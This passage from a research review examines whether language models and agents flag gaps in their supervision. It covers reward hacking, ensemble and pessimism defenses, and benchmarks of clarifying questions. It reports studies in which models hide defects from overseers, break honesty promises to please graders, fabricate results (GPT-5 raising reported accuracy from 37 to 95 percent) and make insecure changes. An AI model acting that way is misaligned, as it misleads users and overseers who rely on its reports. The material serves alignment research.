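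Unlabeled cases have helped with language tasks too. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models were trained to pick the odd one out of five foods. In one version, the other four were always fruit, so "not a fruit" fitted the training data perfectly. On new categories, ordinary reward models often did no better than chance, one in five, while a method that also used unlabeled examples of the new categories learned the intended rule. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) instead uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask about. In a small simulated world with misleading correlations, this method outperformed many other ways of choosing the same number of comparisons.

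Recent results with large language models give some support to both sides. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had coding models write ten programs for each incompletely described task. On average, these programs were less consistent with each other than programs written from complete descriptions. But on one benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically for 50 to 73 percent of the incompletely described tasks, depending on the model, so comparing them gave no sign that anything was missing.

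*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead gives a model several possible clarifications of a question and measures how much its answers change between them. On two sets of text questions, this measure detected incomplete questions best for every model tested alone. A model may therefore default to one reading and still be able to use another when prompted. But the list of clarifications has to include one that changes the answer, which is the realizability assumption again.

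### An experiment on a current large model

A warning can fail because the model doesn't represent the relevant difference, or because the model represents it but the detector doesn't use it. An experiment could separate these explanations by combining Trinh and colleagues' comparison of raw images and internal features with the linear classifier that Li, Lu and colleagues used.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a current large model to sort a medical supplier's emails into urgent and routine. In all 2,000 labeled examples, the urgent emails come from hospitals and the routine ones from pharmacies, so the model could learn to judge either the content or the sender. The test set adds urgent emails from pharmacies and routine ones from hospitals. It also includes emails that differ from the training examples in ways that don't affect urgency, such as their length or the day they arrived, to show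 whether the model asks needless questions.

The researchers would first check whether the model's warnings pick out the missing combinations better than flagging emails at random at the same rate. They would then use their knowledge of the gap to train two simple classifiers to find those combinations, one from the model's internal features and the other from the text itself. Each classifier would need fresh emails for its final test.

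| Model's own warning | Classifier on internal features | Classifier on the text | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The warning is useful for this kind of gap |
| Fails | Works | Works | The model has the information, but the warning doesn't use it |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The skeptics are right about this gap, and an outside monitor is needed |

For this example the second row seems most likely, because a large pretrained model should recognize both urgency and hospitals. A fair test would therefore also include distinctions that pretraining is unlikely to have taught, such as a private meaning the supplier gives to the last digit of an order number. It would need dozens of gaps of both kinds, chosen by people who did not help build the detector, since a designer who knows the gap can easily build an alarm for it. If the warnings caught familiar distinctions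 such as hospital and pharmacy but missed the invented ones, developers would know where they still needed broader supervision.

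## Whether the warning survives training that rewards ignoring it

A warning that passes such a test can still fail later, because developers keep training the model. They usually train it to raise a score from a reward model or an automated grader, and the warning is supposed to show when that score can't be trusted. Developers can measure how often the warning misses errors in ordinary outputs, but that rate may not hold for optimized outputs. Optimization favors whatever scores highest, including errors that raise the score without setting off the warning.

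Suppose a reward model badly overrates 1 percent of a language model's answers, and the warning catches 95 percent of those. That leaves one answer in 2,000 both overrated and unflagged. The system writes 512 answers to each prompt, discards the flagged ones and picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. If overrated answers always outscore sound ones, it picks an overrated answer on about 23 percent of prompts. With 5,000 answers per prompt, that rises to 92 percent. The warning's catch rate is still 95 percent, but because the system discards flagged answers, every overrated answer it picks is one the warning missed.

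Overoptimization means raising a learned score until real quality stops improving or falls. Researchers also call it reward hacking when a model gets the higher score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

### Subtracting the doubt from the score

The usual defense is to lower an answer's score when the estimate behind it is uncertain. If r is the estimated reward, u its uncertainty and λ a constant that the developer chooses, then

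pessimistic score = r − λu

Suppose response A scores 5 ± 3 and response B scores 4 ± 0.5. A wins on the estimates alone. Subtracting the full uncertainty (λ = 1) lowers A to 2 and B to 3.5, so B wins, as it does for any λ above 0.4. The system uses its uncertainty to choose the response more likely to be acceptable, without asking anyone a question.

A third response, C, is a confident wrong answer that deserves a 1. Every member of the ensemble has learned to reward a confident tone, so they all score C close to 6, with a spread of only 0.2. Its pessimistic score is 5.8, higher than the other two. A larger λ doesn't help, because C has a higher estimate and less uncertainty than B, so its lead over B grows.

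An uncertainty penalty therefore works only if large errors come with large uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption formally: the expected size of the reward error is at most an increasing function of the uncertainty. Response C violates the assumption, since its error is 5 points and its uncertainty is 0.2. Singha's method discounts rewards when ensemble members disagree or when annotators do. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent, but only in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, with simulated annotators.

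### Ensembles that share a mistake

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and four models give it 9, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 5, which is a point too high because of one faulty model. The lowest score is 3, and the mean minus half the variance is 2.25. Taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward.

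That condition is easy to meet if the members make their mistakes independently. If each of four models overrates an answer 10 percent of the time, all four do so together only once in 10,000 answers. But if the annotators preferred confident wrong answers in 2 percent of cases, every model learns the same mistake, and adding more models can't bring the rate of shared mistakes below 2 percent.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in the words of their title. They used ensembles to train language models and to pick the best of several finished answers. In both uses, ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking still got through every ensemble because all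 the members made similar errors.

A more recent comparison, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), also leaves the problem unsolved. Fu and Xue trained small language models against several kinds of reward model and scored the results with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. With a single ordinary reward model, the training score kept rising while the larger model's score rose early and then collapsed. Their own design trains several specialized parts within one network and then merges them. It generally did better than ensembles of four models, however the scores were combined, but its results also peaked and then declined. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the other reward models, so the experiment could not detect mistakes made by the annotators.

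### Caution that helped and conservatism that backfired

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether pessimism protects a system. In the first, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. To estimate uncertainty, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This predictor does badly on answers unlike those, and the size of its error is the penalty applied to each answer. They used the same predictor, without retraining, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of tasks outside mathematics.

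The table gives the percentage of right answers, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

| Test | Reward score only | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, including the two it had not been trained for. But on those two, ignoring the reward model and picking the answer that looked most typical worked best. This suggests that the predictor detects unusual answers rather than doubt about what the supervisor wants. In one example that Yu and colleagues give, the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required format. A neat answer that follows the wrong rule might look typical, and the penalty might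 then miss it.

The signal also depended on the reward model's features. When the predictor learned to match the features of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent using the reward model's features. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely but picked worse answers, because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

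The language model never trained against the penalty in this experiment, so it couldn't learn which wrong answers look typical. Picking one answer out of 512 can make any particular answer at most 512 times as likely as before, a limit that doesn't apply to training.

The second paper, *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), does involve training. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B with DPO, using three strengths of the setting that holds a model close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models, while tracking its real accuracy on GSM8K. The measured damage rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, although developers often assume that a more conservative start makes this later stage safer.

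The measure of damage is based on the gap between the average score and the real accuracy, which is the score divided by its starting value minus the accuracy divided by its starting value. If the score rises to 1.5 times its starting value and accuracy falls to 0.9 times its own, the gap is 0.6. The damage is the sum of all the positive gaps during training.

Both results can be right, because the two papers apply caution at different points. Yu and colleagues subtract the doubt from each score when the model chooses. Sahoo and colleagues restrain the model beforehand, then let it maximize the average score with no penalty for doubt. Their ensemble's disagreement rose along with the damage, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, but the training didn't use it. In the earlier example, their method amounts to starting with a model that seldom gives response A, then rewarding A with 5 points and B with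 4.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. It rests on the order of three results, and chance alone would produce that order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety that pushes the model's answers away from the reward models' training data, but their measurements show almost the same variety in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were the closest to that data. The damage measure is also fragile. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about minus 3 million. The formula produces numbers of that size if the first batch contained no right answers, because it then divides later accuracy by almost zero. Negative gaps don't count as damage, so the measure may have missed damage in this run, which came out best. Repeating the training with the disagreement subtracted from the score would be a useful next step.

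### When a model gains by staying silent

A model in training can learn to avoid triggering disagreement in a separate ensemble, but it can't otherwise affect that warning. If the warning is a question or written report from the model itself, training can also change whether the model gives it.

Taylor and colleagues described the most worrying version of this problem in 2016. They considered a learner that pursues an objective and can represent what its programmers believe and want. If the programmers found a defect in the objective, they would want to repair it. The learner would then pursue something else, and its current objective would probably go unmet. A learner that understood this would have a "natural incentive to conceal any defects in its objective function".

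Whether the argument applies depends on the learner's goal. Suppose the tank classifier has become a capable agent that is unsure whether its operators mean tank type or brightness. If its goal is to sort photographs the way they intend, it gains from asking, whatever they reply. But an agent already set on sorting by brightness has a reason not to ask, since a question can only lead to a correction, and this is the agent whose operators most need the warning. Keeping it unaware that reports lead to corrections would not be a lasting solution, because it could easily find out. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of a discoverable fact.

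A model without a lasting goal still has a reason to stay silent if it has learned to do what it expects its grader to reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists "downplaying issues" among the things current AI systems routinely do to score well on tasks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it expects its grader to reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that follows its developers and a model that follows its grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers prefer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite content. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The researchers used documents because a capable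 model might recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

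| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before it learned from any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, but not when it learned that OpenAI's leadership does. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training progressed, while its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

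vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Højmark and colleagues reported. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect may therefore depend on the model or on how much of this training it has had.

Their experiments did not measure whether a model reports thin supervision, and breaking a promise differs from failing to mention that an instruction has two readings. If the effect carries over, a model would ask which reading is meant when it expects credit for asking, and would choose one without comment when it expects credit only for finishing the task. It could then report thin supervision reliably in tests that reward reporting and stop doing so in ordinary use. A fall in the number of questions would also be hard to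 interpret, because the model might understand its users better or might have learned to hide its doubt.

Rewarding OpenAI's confessions separately removes part of this incentive. But a model that optimizes for graders' approval would then optimize for the confession grader's approval, and that grader may not detect a gap the confession leaves out.

### Habits that spread without a reward of their own

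Training can also suppress questions when neither the model nor the developer has any interest in silence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, the change in its average rate T is

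ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the trait tends to appear in answers that training makes more probable.

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 20 percent of its responses. In one step, training multiplies the probability of those responses by 0.8 and that of all the others by 1.05. The covariance between asking a question and the multiplier is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.04, so the rate falls to 16 percent. If training applies the same two factors for ten steps, rescaling the probabilities each time to sum to one, the rate falls to about 1.6 percent. This can happen even if the reward has no rule about questions, because a response that ends in a question earns nothing if nobody replies to it during training.

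Soubki and colleagues showed the effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems with another person's suggested answer and rewarded it only for answering correctly. They varied how often the suggestions were right from one training run to another. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Working out the answer and copying the suggestion had both earned reward fairly often, and training reinforced copying because it was easier.

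How fast training changes a behavior depends partly on how common the behavior is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the push that each batch of training gives a behavior as proportional to the share of responses that show it, multiplied by their average advantage in reward. If the advantages are equal, a behavior seen in one response in ten gets 100 times the push of one seen in one in a thousand. Useful questions that are rare at the start would therefore spread slowly, even if the grader rewards them. Across 318 training runs, the report finds that behaviors present before reinforcement learning can become much more or much less common during it.

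Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it is very improbable at the start.

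This complicates the skeptics' advice to broaden the supervision. Moving the coin around in CoinRun separates "get the coin" from "go right" because only the first rule still earns the reward. Changing the training cases separates "do what the developers want" from "do what the grader rewards" only when the grader makes a mistake, and then the grader rewards the wrong rule. Højmark and colleagues also argue that a wider range of training cases is not enough to remove reward-seeking.

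Van der Weij and colleagues did not measure reports of thin supervision either, so nobody knows whether questions and warnings tend to become more common or disappear in the large training runs of 2026. Repeated runs of Feng and colleagues' puzzle-solving model varied widely, which suggests that the outcome may be close to arbitrary unless the reward covers questions and warnings.

### Following one warning through a training run

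To find out whether the warning survives, researchers would have to measure the same warning before, during and after heavy optimization, on cases where they know what the supervision leaves undetermined. The medical supplier's emails would work, as long as the later training doesn't reveal whether the content or the sender matters. A model that has learned which one matters should stop giving the warning, so its silence wouldn't show that optimization had damaged the warning.

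The researchers would set the warning's threshold once, at the start, so that it goes off on, say, 5 percent of the emails with no gap. At each measurement, about 200 emails with a gap would be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 90 to 80 percent. They would run several versions of the training: against the plain score, against the pessimistic score, and with graders that reward or penalize questions.

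Testing a warning based on disagreement between reward models would require two sets of answers at each measurement, one written before the training and one newly written by the current model. If the warning still catches errors in the old answers but misses those in the new ones, training has shifted the model toward errors that the warning doesn't detect. The reward models would have to stay fixed for this comparison to work.

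If the model instead stops asking questions, the earlier experiment's classifier on internal features would show whether the model still distinguishes the emails with a gap. If it does, Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain why it stopped asking. One copy of the model would learn from documents in which graders reward clarifying questions, and another from documents in which graders penalize them. If the first copy asked about the pharmacy's urgent email and the second filed it as routine without comment, the warning would depend on what the model expects to be rewarded for.

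## Whether language models and agents ask when their instructions fall short

Researchers have mostly tested finished models by giving them requests with something missing and recording whether they ask about it. To ask a useful question, a model has to notice the gap and then ask about it instead of picking an answer itself. In a long task, it also has to keep track of anything it guessed.

How often a model asks about unclear instructions doesn't by itself show why it fails to ask. Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that uses software tools over many steps, has to prepare a sales report from "the latest figures", and two files fit that description. If the agent picks one at step 3 and treats the choice as settled by step 40, its report will contain no warning about it. A model that notices 80 percent of such problems and asks about half of those it notices will ask in 40 percent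 of cases. So will a model that notices only 40 percent and always asks. Rewarding questions might be enough to fix the first model, but the second would also have to get better at noticing the problems.

### Recognizing an ambiguous question and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured separately whether models notice that a question is ambiguous and whether they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. They tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. In one condition the models judged whether a question was ambiguous, and in another they answered it.

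Most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. When the models had to answer the same questions, the Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5 percent of cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered that rate further, although the passages didn't make the questions less ambiguous.

Those figures may overstate how well the models detect ambiguity. Without the passages, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls 70 percent of ambiguous questions and 60 percent of clear ones ambiguous barely distinguishes between them. GPT-4 erred the other way, classifying roughly 90 percent of the clear questions correctly but at most 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. The models also missed some kinds of ambiguity more than others. Compared with people, they more often attributed ambiguity to several people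 or things sharing a name, and less often to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?"

The prompt also told the models to answer, which partly explains why they rarely asked. A direct answer does little harm in a trivia quiz, where the person can ask again. The result shows that these models don't raise ambiguity on their own, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could do so reliably.

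*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 leading models from mid-2025 or earlier abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets included questions with missing details, false premises and answers nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that giving credit only for right answers teaches models to guess.

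The reasoning models may still have had the information they needed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones, which suggests that they detect the gap but don't act on it. However, a model usually can't finish a calculation when a number is missing, whereas it can easily read the 2019 figure from a table when the user meant 2018.

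### Agents with part of their task removed

A wrong guess does more harm in agent work, because many later steps may depend on it. But each question interrupts someone. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied this tradeoff. They deleted details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from tasks that leading agents could mostly complete.

They then ran agents on each shortened task to find out whether the deletion mattered. The agents always failed some tasks, had results that varied from run to run on others, and worked out the missing detail themselves on the rest. A language model filtered out cases in which the deletion had created a different but valid task, such as shortening "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users", which needs no clarification. The final set has 285 tasks.

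The table shows results for 100 tasks that require various software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. With complete instructions, the models solved between 87 and 100 percent of the original tasks. The last column shows how often the models asked on a different set of 100 software repairs.

| Model | Solved, no user to ask | Solved, user available | Attempts with a question | Attempts with a question, software repair |
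|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

All five models recovered a good part of what they had lost. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt, even though the agents could work out the missing detail in 20 of the 100 tasks. It gained less than half as much per question as any other model. A language model reviewing the questions judged that GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38 percent of the attempts in which it asked anything.

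In the software repair tasks, the code often contains information that the instructions leave out, so asking less can be sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent of these tasks whether or not a user was available. GPT-5.2 solved 69 percent without a user and 91 percent when it could ask one, which suggests the user had useful information that Sonnet seldom requested.

Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. Agents then often made confident but wrong assumptions. A missing detail may be easier to notice when it leaves an obvious gap in the instruction, but people tend to write vague phrases instead.

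### What a change of wording does

A developer can easily make an agent ask more or less often by changing its prompt. Suppose a new prompt raises the rate of asking from 20 to 80 percent on tasks with incomplete instructions and from 10 to 70 percent on tasks with complete ones. The agent asks more questions, but it is no better at telling which tasks need them.

Pu and colleagues varied the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 attempts. One version described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Sonnet asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. A user's answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the 142 extra questions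 to the supervisor added only about 0.06 each. Sonnet seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions when told to interrupt less, so it could partly distinguish them from the more useful ones.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk (2026) obtained less encouraging results with data-science tasks in *Ambig-DS*. In one original task, the agent has to predict how many bicycles people will rent, using a column of past data called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a similar-looking column called "val_2" and asked the agent to predict "value". They built 51 such tasks, checked that both columns remained plausible, and kept a complete version of each task for comparison.

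When they were not invited to ask questions, the five agents built their model for the wrong column in 39 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63 percent (GPT-5.4) of the tasks. Guessing between two columns would be wrong about half the time, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well the agents judged the data. The agents failed by presenting a guess as finished work, since they told the user about the choice in their final answer in at most 4 percent of runs, even though some had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes.

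The researchers then let each agent ask one question before it began. GPT-5.4 used the right column in 71 percent of tasks, up from 27 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 96 percent, up from 55 percent. Another language model answered the questions and was always accurate about the missing detail, so real users' answers would probably help somewhat less.

Stoisser and colleagues compared a permissive prompt with a conservative one on these tasks and on 61 others that didn't say how the result would be scored. The permissive prompt led to many questions about fully specified tasks. Most were about style, repeated something already in the instructions or asked for modeling advice. The conservative prompt reduced these questions but also suppressed useful ones. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 asked about none of the tasks with a missing scoring rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about 5 percent of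 them.

One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt, which asked for clarification on 94 percent of the tasks with two possible columns and on none of the complete versions. That is close to ideal, but no combination of model and prompt did well on both these tasks and those with a missing scoring rule. The difference may be that an agent examining the data encounters two columns and has to choose, whereas it can fill in a missing scoring rule with a familiar default, such as accuracy, without facing a choice.

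*AM-Bench* (October 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3. When GPT-Sol received an incomplete request to filter bank transactions, it asked which company to search for, where to write the output and what format to use. Given another incomplete version of that task, GLM-5.3 inspected the files and then asked for the goal, the deliverable and the final action. These examples show that the newer models can identify exactly what a request leaves out, but they don't show how often the models fail to notice that something is missing.

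*SWE-Clar* (2026), also from October, has coding agents question a simulated client before they build software. Its instructions require the agents to clarify critical details, so it tests whether they ask the right questions more than whether they would ask unprompted. Training can also help agents decide whether to ask, and the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions.

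*ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most earlier tests of coding models involved a single function or a repair to existing software. A wrong guess in these tasks usually has local effects. When an agent builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect the architecture and the interfaces that everything else depends on.

### When an agent fills the gap with an invention

An agent shouldn't need to ask about some gaps in its instructions, because almost any supervisor would give the same answer. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents that operate a desktop computer handle such gaps. In one task, the agent was told to make sure a proposal would be accepted, but not which changes were allowed. GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37 to 95 percent, when it could have improved the grammar and style instead. If it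 thought the user might want invented results, it should have asked.

The researchers call this behavior blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They designed 90 tasks and tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4. On average, the models showed the behavior in 80.8 percent of the tasks and in 74.0 percent of the 30 with ambiguous instructions.

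The researchers tried many tasks and kept only those that reliably provoked the behavior, so those percentages don't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The standard prompt also told most agents to return only code or one of a few status codes, and not to declare a task impossible too readily, so an agent that noticed an ambiguity had no proper way to ask about it.

Adding an instruction to reflect before each action lowered the overall rate to 61.4 percent. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent, so that model could avoid much of the behavior when told to look for it. But noticing a problem didn't always stop a model from going ahead. Given a similar instruction about safety, o4-mini wrote that a requested change would let any user of the computer read and alter the files, named a more secure setting, and then made the insecure change anyway.

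### Predicting success before, during and after the work

An agent that works alone for a long time could also warn its supervisor by estimating how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software repairs. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it or after seeing the result. The second copy could read the code but not run it. In another version of the test, the second copy had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

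| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the predictions in the table are far too high. Searching for bugs brought the estimates for finished work closest to the truth, but a supervisor also needs to know which repairs will fail. In a random pair of one successful and one failed repair, the successful one had the higher estimate before the attempt 62 percent of the time for GPT, 53 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for Claude. Guessing would give 50 percent. For ordinary reviews of the finished repair, the figures were 58, 51 and 55 percent.

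Estimating the chance of success before the attempt worked slightly better than estimating it afterward, even though the model had less information. The differences could be due to chance, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the model estimated 45 percent before the attempt because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't confirm. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a neat repair, but the repair failed.

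Searching for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones. A developer could do better by rescaling GPT's original estimates. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, which is more useful, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Estimates made during the work were not much help. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell almost equally for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. For two of the three models, the estimates at some of these points were better calibrated than those from the bug search, mainly because the falling average was passing the true success rate.

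Comparing the three models' predictions didn't solve the problem either. Before the attempts, the models made the same prediction for 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. After the search for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of those shared predictions were right. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement was weak evidence that a prediction was right because the models shared a bias.

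A prediction of success also reflects much more than thin supervision. An agent can understand what its supervisor wants and still fail because the task is too hard. Suppose it fails at 65 of 100 tasks, and only ten of those failures come from something missing in the instructions. A perfect predictor of failure would flag all 65, but clarification wouldn't help with 55 of them. It would also miss any ambiguous task on which the agent happened to guess right.

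### How doubt disappears between steps

A model can notice a gap in its instructions and then lose track of it. Suppose an agent looks up a company's loss carryforward, finds different figures for 2018 and 2019, and considers 2019 slightly more likely to be the year the user meant. It writes only the 2019 figure in its notes. The next step uses that figure to estimate the company's tax, and a later step puts the estimate in a report. Each step may be done correctly, but the notes don't show that the user was almost as likely to have meant 2018.

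Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tracked how agents' forecasts change during a task by having them state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, among the runs that reached each point in the task.

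| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four were much too confident late in a run, although the Gemini figure is based on only 13 late forecasts. An average over the whole run can hide this, because early underconfidence cancels part of the later error. The late overconfidence probably arises because successful runs tend to finish early. A run still going near the limit is usually in trouble, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect that.

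In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far was a better predictor of success than the agent's own forecast. In a random pair of forecasts, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, a rule based on the step count gave the successful run the higher probability about 76 percent of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Qwen's own forecasts did so 53 percent of the time and Llama's only 29 percent, so a supervisor would have done better to reverse Llama's. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did.

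An alarm also has to come early enough to leave the agent time to recover. In the ALFWorld runs with an error, the first one came after about 35 percent of the run for Qwen and 20 percent for Llama. Both models stated an average confidence of about 85 percent in that action. In roughly 60 percent of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but at most one run in ten succeeded, because the recovery had used up too many steps. The tasks had clear instructions, so the study shows how agents fail to notice problems in general, not gaps in their instructions specifically.

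One remedy is to pass the doubt along with the result. A bare "55 percent" doesn't tell the next step what the alternative was, while a full written explanation makes the notes longer at every step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, published in November, have the agent pass on a list of candidate answers instead. Each has a weight and a compressed copy of the model's internal representation of that answer. When new evidence arrives, the update has the form

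new weight ∝ ((1 − α) × old weight + α × weight from the new evidence) × exp(ρ)

where α controls how far the new evidence replaces the old view and ρ is a learned adjustment for each candidate. Suppose the agent passes on weights of 0.55 for 2019 and 0.45 for 2018, and then finds an email that would by itself suggest 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.5 and no further adjustment, the new weights are 0.375 and 0.625. The agent switches to 2018, which it could not have done if its notes had held only the 2019 figure.

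Shi and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. In all eight combinations, it separated right from wrong answers better than four earlier methods for passing on uncertainty. The largest gain was for Mistral on a set of mathematics questions. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 72 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the best earlier method. The method also processed 61 percent less text on average than one that stores and reflects on written explanations. The models corrected fewer inherited errors when the researchers passed on only the probabilities or a short written summary.

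The method needs access to the model's internal states, so outside users of a closed model can't apply it. Its learned parts may also need retraining when the model changes. More fundamentally, the method again relies on the realizability assumption, because its first step fixes the list of candidates, apart from a catch-all "other" in some versions. If the agent never considered 2018, it has no doubt about the year to pass on. The tests gave the models private and public evidence about questions with known answers, and did not include incomplete user instructions.

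### Help requests from robots

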